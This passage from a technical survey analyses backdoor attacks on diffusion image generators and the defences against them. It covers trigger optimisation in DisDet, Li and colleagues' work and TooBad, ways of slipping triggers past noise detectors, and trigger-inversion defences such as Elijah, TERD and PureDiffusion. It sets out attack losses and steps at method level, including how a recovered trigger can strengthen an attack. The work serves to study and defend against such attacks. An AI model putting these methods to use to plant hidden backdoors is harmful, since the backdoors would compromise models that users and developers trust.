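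That link can be harder to learn for one target than for another. UIBDiffusion reached an ASR of 100% within 10 passes through the data at a poison rate of 30% when the target was a hat, but needed a poison rate of 70% when it was a shoe. The optimisation of $\tau$ could not account for this difference, because it would have produced the same pattern for either target.

DIFF2 offers further evidence that a trigger that fools a classifier is not necessarily easy for a diffusion model to learn. Li and colleagues tried computing a separate trigger for each picture, which should fool the surrogate classifier at least as well as one shared pattern. But after the backdoored model purified the pictures, the classifier misclassified only 59.2% of those with separate triggers, compared with 81.7% of those with the shared trigger, and accuracy on clean pictures fell to 47.6%. They suspect that the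 separate triggers looked so much like random noise that the model, in learning to preserve them, also learned to leave noise in clean pictures.

If a trigger is hard to learn, an attacker who controls training can use more poisoned data or train for longer. The attacker needs gradients from the diffusion model itself to choose a trigger that suits a particular model and target.

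## Optimising the trigger through the denoising process

Three attacks compute the trigger from the diffusion model's gradient. They differ in how much of the denoising chain that gradient passes through. In DisDet, from February 2024, the gradient passes through a single network call. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, from June 2024, Li and colleagues shorten the chain to between 3 and 10 calls and keep updating the trigger during backdoor training. TooBad, from June 2026, optimises the trigger only once, on a clean model with frozen weights, and then plants the backdoor.

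### DisDet: a gradient through one network call

In *DisDet*, Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024) first built a detector for triggers in the starting noise. The values in ordinary starting noise follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector sorts the values of an incoming noise image into 50 bins and scores the image by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this histogram and one of ordinary noise. It rejects an image whose score is more than three standard deviations above the average for ordinary noise, a threshold of 0.067 on CIFAR-10. Noise with TrojDiff's trigger, a Hello Kitty picture, scored 0.183 on average, and noise with BadDiffusion's glasses scored 0.269. The detector caught both every time. Such a check would suit a service that lets customers supply their own starting noise.

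Sui and colleagues then switched sides and optimised a trigger to pass this check. They used TrojDiff's form of triggered noise, $\tilde{x}_T = (1-\gamma)\delta + \gamma\epsilon$, with $\gamma = 0.6$. With the clean model's weights frozen, gradient descent on $\delta$ lowers

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\tilde{x}_T,\; t\big)\big\rVert^2 \;+\; \tau\,\mathbb{E}\,\max\big(D(\tilde{x}_T) - \phi,\, 0\big).$$

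Here $y$ is the target image, $D$ is the detection score, $\phi$ is a limit well below the detector's threshold, and $\tau$ sets the weight of the second term. An ordinary histogram gives no useful gradient, because a small change to a value usually leaves it in the same bin. Sui and colleagues therefore gave each bin smooth edges, so a value near an edge counts partly towards the bins on both sides of it.

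The first term measures the clean network's error in estimating the noise in a mixture of the target and the trigger. Computing it requires no sampling, so each update takes one forward and one backward pass, as on a classifier.

This error can partly substitute for the whole chain. If the network made no error along the path from the target to the triggered noise, a suitable sampler would retrace the path and arrive at the target. But the loss covers only points on that path. A real sampler makes small errors that take it off the path, and it then runs the network on images that the trigger optimisation did not cover.

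Sui and colleagues give another reason for the term. Backdoor training later lowers the same error by changing the weights. If the trigger has already lowered it, a slight change to the weights may be enough, which would keep the backdoored model close to the clean one. In their test, adding the term cut the loss at the start of backdoor training from 205.1 to 74.3. The FID of the finished model fell from 4.50 to 4.17 with 200 sampling steps, so its ordinary images were slightly better. They offer only sample pictures to show the effect on the attack itself.

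With Mickey Mouse as the target on CIFAR-10, 99.9% of triggered noise images passed the detector and the ASR was 99.9%. FID was 4.39, compared with 4.60 for the clean model. With the whole class of horses as the target, the ASR was 82.0%. TrojDiff's fixed trigger reached 90.1% with no detector, so evading detection lowered the ASR by about eight points. Because DisDet keeps TrojDiff's loss, the attacker presumably still needs TrojDiff's altered sampler.

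The learned trigger passes the check even though its values are large. Triggered noise is $0.4\delta + 0.6\epsilon$, and its values need a variance of 1 to match the bell curve. The random part contributes 0.36, so the trigger must contribute the other 0.64, which requires the values in $\delta$ to have a standard deviation of about 2. This fits Sui and colleagues' observation that the average size of the trigger's values grew during optimisation as the detection score fell. They suspect that optimisation makes the trigger resemble Gaussian noise.

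The imitation works only when images are examined one at a time. Every triggered image contains the same $\delta$, so two of them would have a correlation of about 0.64. Two ordinary noise images of CIFAR-10 size typically have a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative. A service could therefore find the trigger easily by comparing incoming noise images with one another.

### Alternating trigger and model updates

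Li and colleagues optimise the trigger for the finished picture. They minimise $\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\lVert S_\theta(\epsilon+\delta) - y\rVert^2$, the picture's squared distance from the target, where $S_\theta$ is the shortened sampling chain. The trigger may change each value by at most $C$, usually 0.2, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. This is the inner problem of a bi-level optimisation. In the outer problem, the attacker trains the weights with the ordinary loss on clean examples and the following loss on poisoned ones:

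$$\big\lVert \epsilon + \zeta_t\,\delta - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, t)\big\rVert^2, \qquad x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,\delta + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

$$\zeta_t = \frac{u_t - u_{t-1}}{\sqrt{u_t^2-1} - \sqrt{u_{t-1}^2-1}}, \qquad u_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

For small steps, the factor $\zeta_t$ is close to $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. That is twice the multiplier in BadDiffusion's loss, as VillanDiffusion's theory requires for deterministic samplers. On CIFAR-10, the attacker alternates between the two problems:

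1. The attacker adds the current trigger to random noise and generates a picture with ten steps of DDIM.
2. With the weights frozen, the gradient of the picture's distance from the target passes back through all ten steps to $\delta$.
3. The attacker changes $\delta$ against the gradient and cuts its values back to the limit $C$.
4. After a set number of these updates, the attacker freezes $\delta$ and updates the weights once.
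5. The attacker returns to step 1 with the new weights.

LIRA alternates in the same way for classifiers. With a diffusion model, alternating should also make the distance from the target a more useful guide for optimising the trigger, because triggered noise produces images closer to the target once the weights start to change.

The same framework can attack an image editor, which fills in a blanked-out part of a photograph according to a text instruction. The trigger is added to the photograph instead of the starting noise. A small network computes a different trigger for each photograph, with zeros in the blanked-out area, where any change would be conspicuous. When the trigger is present, the backdoored editor returns the target regardless of the instruction. Li and colleagues used a limit of 0.04 here, because people look at photographs more closely than at noise.

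| Model | FID, clean | FID, backdoored | MSE from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% of training data poisoned | 12.80 | 11.76 | 0.0031 |
| CelebA-HQ, 30% poisoned | 12.39 | 11.19 | 0.0046 |
| Image editor (MS COCO photographs) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.0069 |

These figures show no loss of quality in ordinary images. The MSE is small, but it is an average and Li and colleagues report no ASR, so the attack's failure rate is unclear. In the UIBDiffusion experiments, images from an unpoisoned model had an MSE of 0.24 from one target. If failed attacks had the same MSE here, an average of 0.0031 could mean that every image was slightly off or that about 1% missed the target completely.

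Raising the poison rate on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 50% made the generated target more exact, reducing MSE from 0.00006 to 0.000002, but made ordinary images worse, increasing FID from 14.98 to 18.31. The FID at 50% is 43% higher than the clean model's, although Li and colleagues call the result comparable.

Training from scratch on one graphics card took about 3 days for CIFAR-10 and 12 days for CelebA-HQ. The researchers attribute the time on CelebA-HQ to the larger images and the repeated sampling, even though they cut the chain to three steps for that dataset. The image editor took only half an hour because they fine-tuned it, with five passes through about 10,000 photographs.

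Fine-tuning also works on CIFAR-10, where thirty passes at a poison rate of 10% gave an MSE of 0.00003 and an FID of 8.22. Li and colleagues point out that this FID is lower than the clean model's 12.80. But that clean model appears to have been trained from scratch, so the comparison does not show whether the attack improved or damaged the pretrained model.

### How faint the trigger is, and what optimising it adds

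A trigger computed through ten DDIM steps might work only with that sampler. Li and colleagues tested a backdoored CIFAR-10 model with DPM-Solver, another fast sampler, and got an MSE of 0.0031, the same as in their main test. They conclude that their loss works with a wide range of samplers. But both samplers are deterministic. According to VillanDiffusion's theory, a random sampler would apply twice the correction needed, so the result may not extend to the original DDPM sampler.

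They also propose a supposedly stealthier version in which the trigger changes every time. The attacker draws $\delta'$ from a normal distribution centred on $\delta$ with variance 1, then adds it to ordinary noise, which also has variance 1, so the sum as defined has variance 2. With 3,072 values, the sampling error of the variance is about 0.026, so anyone who computed the variance would notice the difference. The histogram detector from *DisDet* should detect it too, since the divergence from ordinary noise is 0.15, more than twice the detector's threshold. The single fixed trigger, with values no larger than 0.2, would hardly change the histogram. The changing trigger's very low MSE of 0.00002 may come from the same flaw, because a network can easily learn to recognise noise with twice the usual variance.

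Li and colleagues tried two simple defences. Five passes of fine-tuning on all the clean CIFAR-10 training images left an MSE of 0.0070, so the backdoor survived. Clipping values at each sampling step raised the MSE only from 0.0031 to 0.0035. Li and colleagues sampled with DDIM, which is deterministic, and most VillanDiffusion backdoors also survived clipping with deterministic samplers, so this result does not show that the optimised trigger resists clipping better than others.

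Li and colleagues show that a faint, optimised trigger can work, but they do not compare it with a random pattern of the same strength, so it is unclear how much the optimisation contributes. A detector can pick out any pattern of this strength from the noise, so training might plant a random one almost as well, without any gradient through the denoising chain.

When they tested the editor's backdoor as a watermark, they also gave the same kind of triggered photographs to a model without the backdoor, to check whether the trigger works on its own. That model's output had an average MSE of 0.452 from the target, compared with 0.026 for the watermarked model, so nearly all of the effect came from training.

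### TooBad: optimising once on a clean model

TooBad's attacker finishes the trigger before training begins. With $\theta_0$ for the frozen weights of the clean model, $d$ for a measure of distance between pictures and $n$ for the number of values in the noise, the problem has the form

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\, d\big(S_{\theta_0}(\epsilon+\delta),\, y\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 0.15,\;\; \lVert\delta\rVert_0 \le 0.2\,n .$$

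The trigger may therefore change at most a fifth of the values, and none by more than 0.15. The attacker updates the trigger 50 times by projected gradient descent, then fixes it and fine-tunes the model on clean and poisoned examples.

A trigger that already steers the clean model towards the target should need less poison, because training has less left to do. A simple model shows how large the saving could be. Let a single number describe the picture that triggered noise produces, with 1 for the target and $m$ for what the clean model generates. Clean examples pull the number towards $m$ with strength 1, because triggered noise resembles ordinary noise, and poisoned examples pull it towards 1 with strength $p$. Training settles at

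$$\frac{m + p}{1 + p}, \qquad\text{which falls short of the target by}\qquad \frac{1-m}{1+p} .$$

Suppose that the attack works if the shortfall is at most 0.1. An arbitrary trigger with $m = 0$ then needs $p = 9$, while an optimised one with $m = 0.8$ needs only $p = 1$, so optimising the trigger removes the need for most of the poisoned examples.

However, TooBad's experiments use a random sampler with 1,000 steps, which may erase most of the trigger's influence on a clean model. If $m$ is close to 0 with that sampler, there must be another explanation. For example, the optimised trigger might be easier for the network to detect early in training.

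The main text does not give the number of steps the gradient passes through, but the running times allow a rough estimate. On CIFAR-10, 50 epochs of fine-tuning take about 2 hours, or about 2.9 milliseconds per training image for a forward and backward pass. The 50 trigger updates take about 5 minutes, or 6 seconds each. Each update uses 32 noise samples, so a forward and backward pass through one step should take about 0.09 seconds, which allows about 65 steps per update. Frozen weights need no gradients, which might raise the number to about 100, but small batches often use a graphics card less efficiently, which would lower it. Optimising through all 1,000 steps would take about an hour, so the attack almost certainly uses a shortened chain, as Li and colleagues did.

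### TooBad's attack results

The main experiments use a picture of a fedora hat as the target and fine-tune CIFAR-10 models for 50 passes. The poison rate is a share of all the training data, so 0.2% is 100 images:

| Poison rate | ASR, VillanDiffusion | ASR, UIBDiffusion | ASR, TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

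TooBad's advantage was greatest at the lowest poison rates, and its advantage over VillanDiffusion was small at 10%. In the paper's results at that rate, TooBad had a lower MSE (0.0023 compared with 0.0043), but VillanDiffusion had a higher structural similarity to the target (0.986 compared with 0.961). This contradicts the paper's statement that TooBad was better on every measure at 10%.

The results with a cat or a stop sign as the target were similar. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, the ASR was 66% for the cat and 63% for the stop sign. At 0.5%, it was 83% for the cat and 81% for the stop sign, although the abstract gives more than 85% for that rate. At 5%, it was 99% for both.

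TooBad also trains quickly. At a poison rate of 5%, it reached nearly 100% ASR within three to five passes through the data. VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion had not begun to work by then, and needed 30 to 50 passes to approach the same performance. Five passes take about 12 minutes at the reported speed, so the whole attack takes less than 20 minutes, including making the trigger. Li and colleagues needed 3 days, but they trained from scratch on an older graphics card, so the comparison is not a fair one.

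Score-based models are harder to backdoor, and every attack needed far more poison:

| Poison rate | ASR, VillanDiffusion | ASR, UIBDiffusion | ASR, TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| 50% | 70% | 65% | 98% |
| 70% | 72% | 69% | 100% |

For CelebA-HQ, the experiment used a latent diffusion model, so the trigger is in the compressed noise, which reduces the computation needed to optimise it. At a poison rate of 5%, the attack success rate was 98% for TooBad, 32% for VillanDiffusion and 19% for UIBDiffusion. At 10%, the rates were 99%, 76% and 71%.

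A low poison rate matters less here than in an attack on a public dataset, because TooBad's attacker controls training and nobody else has to see the poisoned examples. A low rate still makes training faster and does less damage to ordinary images. The paper reports that TooBad's models had the lowest FID when all three attacks were applied to the same five pretrained models at poison rates between 0.2% and 5%. The other two attacks did not work at most of those rates, so the test shows little about how much a working backdoor of either kind would reduce image quality.

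### Problems with the comparison

The TooBad experiments produced much lower figures for UIBDiffusion than Han and colleagues originally reported. Han and colleagues claim a higher attack success rate than earlier attacks at low poison rates. At a 5% poison rate, they reported 100% for UIBDiffusion and 56% for VillanDiffusion. With the same hat target and the same 50 epochs of fine-tuning, the TooBad experiments gave 16% and 38%, which reverses the order. At a 10% poison rate, Han and colleagues reported a structural similarity of 0.99 for UIBDiffusion, compared with 0.75 in the TooBad experiments.

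The pictures were also further from the target in the rerun, so the definition of success can't explain the whole gap. One possible cause is trigger strength. Han and colleagues report a strength that seems too low for their results, so anyone who follows their description may plant a weaker trigger than they did.

The discrepancies do not always favour TooBad. On score-based models, UIBDiffusion had an ASR of 65% in the rerun with half of the data poisoned, but 12% in the original experiments. Different set-ups are therefore a more likely explanation than deliberately weak baselines. On CelebA-HQ, Han and colleagues reached an ASR of 100% with 20% of the data poisoned. This does not contradict the rerun, because they attacked a model that generates 256×256-pixel images directly, and the rerun poisoned at most 10% of that dataset.

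If the original UIBDiffusion figure is right, TooBad has no advantage in ASR at a 5% poison rate, though it still trains faster. The TooBad paper also says that earlier attacks typically need a poison rate of 10%, but Chou and colleagues had already found 5% sufficient for BadDiffusion, and Li and colleagues used 5% in their main CIFAR-10 experiment. The tenfold reduction from 5% to 0.5% would still be large, but it is half the reduction that the TooBad paper describes.

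TooBad changes both the trigger and how the attacker blends it into the poisoned images, so its results combine the effects of the two changes. The experiments in the main text vary the target, the type of model and the dataset, and test how removing the limits on the trigger affects detection, but none of them separates these two effects. Running VillanDiffusion's stop sign with the new blending, and the optimised trigger with the old blending, would separate them. Testing a random pattern within the same limits would show whether the optimisation matters or only the trigger's form.

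The TooBad paper cites the attack by Li and colleagues but leaves it out of the comparison. It is the closest earlier method, since it also optimises a faint trigger through the sampling chain. The published figures do not suggest that it would perform worse than TooBad at ordinary poison rates. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, its MSE was 0.0031, compared with 0.0038 for TooBad. With 10% poisoned and 30 passes of fine-tuning, its MSE was 0.00003, while TooBad's after 50 passes was 0.0023. The samplers differ and the scale of the pixel values may differ, so we cannot tell from these figures which attack is better. Li and colleagues report no results below 5%, where TooBad's results are most unusual.

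The stated limits on TooBad's trigger also look too tight for its success rates. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.15 to a fifth of the 3,072 values has an $L_2$ norm of at most 3.7. Triggered and ordinary noise are then so close that a model that generates the target from 98% of triggered noise must also generate it from at least 5% of ordinary noise. Users would soon notice a hat in one picture out of twenty, and FID should get worse. The most likely explanation is that the limit applies to pixel values from 0 to 1, which would make the trigger twice as strong on the scale of the noise and resolve the conflict with the success rates.

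### Who optimised triggers on diffusion models first

TooBad claims to be the first to optimise a trigger for diffusion models without an auxiliary classifier, but the two papers from 2024 contradict this. Without using a classifier, Sui and colleagues computed their trigger with gradients from a frozen diffusion model, and Li and colleagues passed gradients through several denoising steps. TooBad cites Li and colleagues' paper but not *DisDet*, the paper by Sui and colleagues.

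*DisDet* also anticipated the main idea behind TooBad, that fitting the trigger to the clean model first leaves less for backdoor training to change. Sui and colleagues used the idea mainly to preserve image quality and did not test whether it reduces the amount of poison needed. Their training gives clean and poisoned examples equal weight at every update, which is far from a poison rate of 0.2%. More than a year before TooBad, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) presented a defence that could also be used to strengthen backdoor attacks.

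TooBad seems to be the first attack to optimise a trigger through the sampling chain of a frozen clean model. DisDet also froze the clean model but did not differentiate through the chain, and Li and colleagues differentiated through it while still changing the weights. TooBad also seems to be the first to report working backdoors in the starting noise at poison rates below 1%.

Nobody seems to have independently reproduced that second result yet. The *BackdoorDM* benchmark would be a natural place to test it, but it first appeared in February 2025, 16 months before TooBad. There is good reason to wait for a reproduction, since the ASR of UIBDiffusion differed greatly when another group ran the attack.

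## Recovering triggers from a suspect model by gradient descent

A defender who has downloaded a suspect model can use gradient descent, as an attacker would, to search for a trigger. The defender keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a pattern until the model gives the same output on every input that carries it. This search, called trigger inversion, is harder than making a trigger because the defender does not know the target output, or even whether the model has a backdoor.

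### One search per class

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, deals with the unknown target by trying every class of a classifier. For each class $t$, it looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $k$ that solve

$$\min_{m,k}\; \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,k),\, t\big) + \lambda\, \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, like the blend ratio in the Blended attack. The first term falls as the model assigns more images to class $t$, and the second keeps the altered area small. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean images, but no poisoned ones.

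Every class has such a pattern, since a picture of a bird pasted over the whole image will make any good classifier predict "bird". A backdoored class should need a much smaller one. Neural Cleanse therefore takes the absolute difference between each class's total mask size and the median across classes, and divides it by 1.4826 times the median of these differences. It flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and the result is above 2.

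Suppose that nine classes need masks of 88, 90, 92, 95, 97, 100, 101, 104 and 110 pixels, and the tenth needs 12. The median is 96 and the median difference from it is 5.5, which gives a spread of about 8.2. The tenth class scores 84 / 8.2, or about 10, while the class with the largest mask scores 1.7.

### Triggers that do not fit the search

Neural Cleanse works best when the trigger is small, identical on every image and effective on every class. A faint trigger usually covers the whole image, so its mask total can be large. A 3×3 sticker needs a mask total of 9, but a pattern blended over a whole CIFAR-10 image at a ratio of 0.2 needs 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205. That is twice the mask total of an ordinary class in the example, so the backdoored class would not stand out.

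Input-dependent triggers, such as Nguyen and Tran's, break the assumption of a single pattern, because no one pattern reproduces the attack on all images.

Inversion can still work when the trigger does not appear in the training data, because the backdoor is still in the weights. Sleeper Agent is difficult to invert because its patch works on only one source class, so a search that averages over images of all classes gives a low score even to the correct patch. The defender could search each pair of source and target classes separately, but this takes 90 searches instead of 10 for ten classes, and 999,000 instead of 1,000 for a thousand classes.

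In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic and colleagues search for several kinds of trigger without using gradients. Their defender can run the model but not inspect it, for example because a supplier provides it as a sealed program. The defender chooses a type of trigger, such as a patch, a blended pattern or an image filter, and changes a candidate at random. The search keeps changes that raise the attack success rate (ASR) and, early on, some that lower it, which helps it escape local optima. A small improvement to the trigger may not change any image's predicted class, so the search uses a smooth approximation of the ASR, which had a correlation of 0.9998 with the real rate. Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection, including for attacks on a single source class, but the defender has to think of the right type of trigger first.

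### Encoders have no classes to try

A contrastive encoder returns only embeddings, so DECREE (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) detects backdoors by looking for the smallest pattern that gives different images nearly the same embedding. This pattern has to cover much of the image in a clean encoder, but a small patch may be enough in a backdoored one. VL-Trojan's attacker optimised a similar quantity to pull the embeddings of triggered images together.

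This search does not require triggered images to be separate from the target class, so the entanglement that defeats several other defences should matter less. However, a search for one small pattern could easily miss the optimised trigger of Sun and colleagues, which covers most of the image and varies between images.

### The shift in the predicted noise

A diffusion model can generate any image, so a defender cannot try every target. With a known target, the defender could minimise the distance between the generated picture and the target, as attackers do. Without one, the defender can look for the multiple of the trigger that a network backdoored by BadDiffusion adds to its noise estimate. A loss that looks for this shift is

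$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta\big(x_t(\delta,\epsilon),\,t\big) - \lambda_t\,\delta \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $x_t(\delta,\epsilon)$ is the image that the sampler has reached at step $t$ after starting from $\epsilon+\delta$, and $\lambda_t$ is the multiple of the trigger that the network should return.

The defence Elijah (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) was the first to invert triggers in diffusion models. *PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) reports that Elijah uses only the first denoising step and sets $\lambda$ to 0.5. The gradient therefore passes through a single network call, as in DisDet.

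At the first denoising step, the input is almost pure noise, so a clean network returns nearly all of it, $\epsilon+\delta$. Subtracting $0.5\,\delta$ leaves $\epsilon+0.5\,\delta$, and gradient descent can lower the loss only by shrinking $\delta$ towards zero. A network backdoored by BadDiffusion returns about $\epsilon+0.5\,\delta$ for the true trigger, so the same subtraction leaves only $\epsilon$. The true trigger and a blank pattern are therefore both good solutions, and the search can end at either.

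The value 0.5 does not suit every attack. TrojDiff's network returns only the noise, so the correct multiple is 0. The multiple is about 1 for a backdoor designed for deterministic samplers. The network then returns $\epsilon+\delta$ at the first step, which is almost exactly what a clean network would return, so minimising Elijah's loss does not reveal the trigger.

### TERD: comparing two noise images

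Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, avoid choosing a multiple. They add the same candidate trigger to two noise images, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and minimise

$$\Big\lVert \big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\delta,\epsilon_1),t)-\epsilon_1\big] - \big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\delta,\epsilon_2),t)-\epsilon_2\big] \Big\rVert_2 - \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2 .$$

If $\delta$ is the true trigger, both brackets contain the same multiple of it, and these multiples cancel whatever their value. The last term slightly rewards larger patterns to keep the search from ending at a blank one.

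Here $x_t$ is a point on the attacker's forward process, so it depends on the unknown target image. Mo and colleagues deal with this in two stages:

1. For 3,000 updates, they use only the noisiest 1% of the process, where the target has almost no weight, and put random noise in its place. The gradient passes through one network call for each noise image.
2. For another 1,000 updates, they generate an estimate of the target from the current trigger with ten steps of DDIM. They use this estimate at both ends of the process, and the gradient also passes back through the ten steps.

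Across three attacks, the recovered trigger's average $L_2$ distance from the original was 21.90 with the first stage alone, 23.56 with the second alone and 18.33 with both. The search took 11 to 25 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 30 to 54 hours for training the models.

TERD then uses the recovered trigger to decide whether the model is backdoored. It calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence from ordinary noise at each position, which for BadDiffusion is half the square of the trigger's value there. A high average across positions suggests a trigger spread over the whole image, and a high variance suggests a patch. TERD flags a model if either is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean models. Mo and colleagues report that it correctly classified all 120 backdoored and 100 clean models on CIFAR-10. It also made no errors on models trained on larger face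 photographs, or at poison rates down to 2%.

They report that clean models give nearly blank patterns, but the loss does not guarantee this. A network that returned its whole input would make the first term zero for any $\delta$, and the reward for size would then make the pattern grow. The method therefore relies on how real networks respond to large, unfamiliar patterns.

Mo and colleagues also tested weaker triggers by scaling the originals down. Reducing TrojDiff's trigger to a tenth of its strength made detection worse, but it also degraded the model's ordinary images, which they say would give the attack away. This does not rule out other faint triggers. Scaling reduces the $L_2$ norm of a 14×14 colour patch with every value at 1 from about 24 to 2.4, so triggered noise overlaps heavily with ordinary noise. A change of 0.2 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image is just as hard to see,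 but its norm of 11 makes it much easier for the network to detect.

### PureDiffusion: following the shift over more steps

PureDiffusion applies Elijah's loss to more than one step. In the 2024 version, Truong and Le backpropagate through up to the first ten denoising steps. To find $\lambda_t$, they plant a second backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model and measure how much of that trigger appears in the network's output at each step. They argue that the result also holds for the unknown trigger, because $\lambda_t$ depends on the noise schedule and not on the trigger's shape. For BadDiffusion, they derive

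$$\lambda_t = \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}} ,$$

which is the multiplier in BadDiffusion's own training loss. With their noise schedule, it is 0.5025 at the first step and barely changes over the next 50. Elijah's 0.5 was therefore almost exactly right for this attack, and any improvement must come from using more steps. Mo and colleagues are mistaken when they give BadDiffusion's multiple at that step as 1 and call Elijah's value a compromise.

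On ten combinations of trigger and target, PureDiffusion's recovered triggers produced the target 69% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 100% for Elijah's. All the reported rates are multiples of 6.25%, which suggests 16 pictures per trigger, so small differences mean little.

Truong and Le (2025) extended the search to the first 50 steps and to TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. Each update uses one of these steps, chosen at random, so the gradient passes through about 25 network calls on average. A search takes about 40 seconds on one graphics card. They also added a second loss, which compares the outputs for two noise images in nearly the same way as TERD's. The first loss alone gave an ASR of 92.75% and a distance of 29.82 from the original trigger. Using the second loss afterwards cut the distance to 18.26 but raised the ASR only to 93.12%.

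They tested all three defences on 200 backdoored and 100 clean models. The "difficult" triggers, which they chose themselves, included warning signs and a larger stop sign. The table gives the share of all models that each defence classified correctly:

| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Default | 75.01% | 97.47% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 33.40% | 41.16% | 95.09% |
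| TrojDiff | Default | 57.89% | 95.03% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 38.17% | 76.97% | 98.83% |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 27.71% | 91.26% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 28.31% | 32.58% | 82.71% |

Since a third of the models were clean, a defence that never flagged anything would score 33%. Several of Elijah's and TERD's results are no better. TERD nearly matched its original results on the default triggers, so its perfect record seems to have depended on fairly easy triggers.

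### Using an inverted trigger to strengthen an attack

Truong and Le found that the recovered trigger worked better than the original in nearly half of their 2025 experiments. An attacker can use the same method to find a trigger that activates a backdoor more reliably. After planting the backdoor with a drawn trigger, such as a warning sign, the attacker freezes the weights and optimises the trigger with PureDiffusion's first loss, starting from the drawing. This loss does not include the target image, because the backdoored weights already lead to it.

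Truong and Le tested this on models with 5 to 100 epochs (passes through the data) of backdoor training. The original trigger reached an ASR of about 90% after 100 epochs. The strengthened trigger matched that after 5 epochs and reached 100% after 20. Strengthening the trigger therefore reduces the training needed by a factor of about 20, since the optimisation takes little time. A backdoor that seems too weak to be dangerous may also become dangerous with only a better trigger.

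*TooBad*, also by Truong and Le, differs from the 2025 method by optimising the trigger before the backdoor training and limiting the trigger's size. Truong and Le say the strengthened trigger is harder for people to notice because its shape becomes distorted, but they do not measure this.

### Testing the defences on learned triggers

The TooBad experiments ran the three defences against both drawn and learned triggers. The table gives accuracy, with the share of backdoored models caught in brackets:

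| Attack | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 32% (15%) | 91% (86%) | 100% (100%) |
| UIBDiffusion | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| TooBad | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| TooBad without size limit | 28% (10%) | 85% (77%) | 100% (100%) |
| TooBad without sparsity limit | 13% (3%) | 18% (12%) | 20% (14%) |

Optimising the trigger did little to hide it. Without the size limit, TooBad's learned trigger was almost as easy to detect as VillanDiffusion's stop sign. The limit on how many values may change mattered much less. With that limit removed, the best defence caught only 14% of the models. A random pattern as faint as TooBad's might evade the defences just as well, but the table does not include one.

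The size limit would be a problem for TERD even if it recovered the trigger perfectly. For a patch that covers a fifth of the image with every value at 1, the divergence has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.04. If every value is instead 0.15, TooBad's limit, the average is 0.002 and the variance 0.00002, which may well be within the normal range for clean models.

Some of the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile, so the share of backdoored models caught is a safer guide. TERD had 91% accuracy on VillanDiffusion and caught 86% of the backdoored models, so it must have correctly classified more than 91% of the clean ones. If the tests used the same clean models for every attack, TERD would still have classified most of them correctly when it missed every TooBad model, and its accuracy on TooBad could not be 0%.

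The reported distance between TERD's recovered pattern and TooBad's trigger is 40.16, but the trigger's own norm is at most 7.4 even on the looser reading of its limits. A blank pattern would have been much closer, so TERD must have returned a large pattern, which normally counts as a sign of a backdoor. TERD could have missed every backdoored model only if clean models gave similarly large patterns, or if the distances are on a different scale.

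The results also conflict with Truong and Le's 2025 paper, in which PureDiffusion caught 97.02% of models with an "invisible" trigger, limited in size to resemble ordinary noise. Checking the recovered trigger caught only 23.65% of these models, but checking the generated pictures caught 96.52%. The closest match in the TooBad table is the version with a size limit but no sparsity limit, and PureDiffusion caught 14% of those models. A stricter size limit could explain the difference.

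In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Li and colleagues report that their backdoor survived fine-tuning and clipping, and that adversarial neuron pruning and Elijah were completely ineffective against it. Elijah's failure is weak evidence that the trigger is hard to detect, because Elijah also misses most VillanDiffusion backdoors with visible triggers. Their loss is designed for deterministic samplers, so even a conspicuous trigger would leave almost no trace at the first step, the only one Elijah checks.

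The results for TooBad and for Li and colleagues' trigger come from the designers of those attacks. Truong and Le at least had good reason to run PureDiffusion properly, since it is their own defence. The TooBad table also tests UIBDiffusion independently, but the UIBDiffusion backdoor was much weaker in the TooBad paper's main experiments than in the original ones, which may have left less for a defender to find. In the 2025 paper, all three defences recovered less effective triggers at a poison rate of 10% than at higher rates. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of defences against TooBad, or a newer defence that reliably catches faint learned triggers in the starting noise.

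### Why a different trigger can still expose a backdoor

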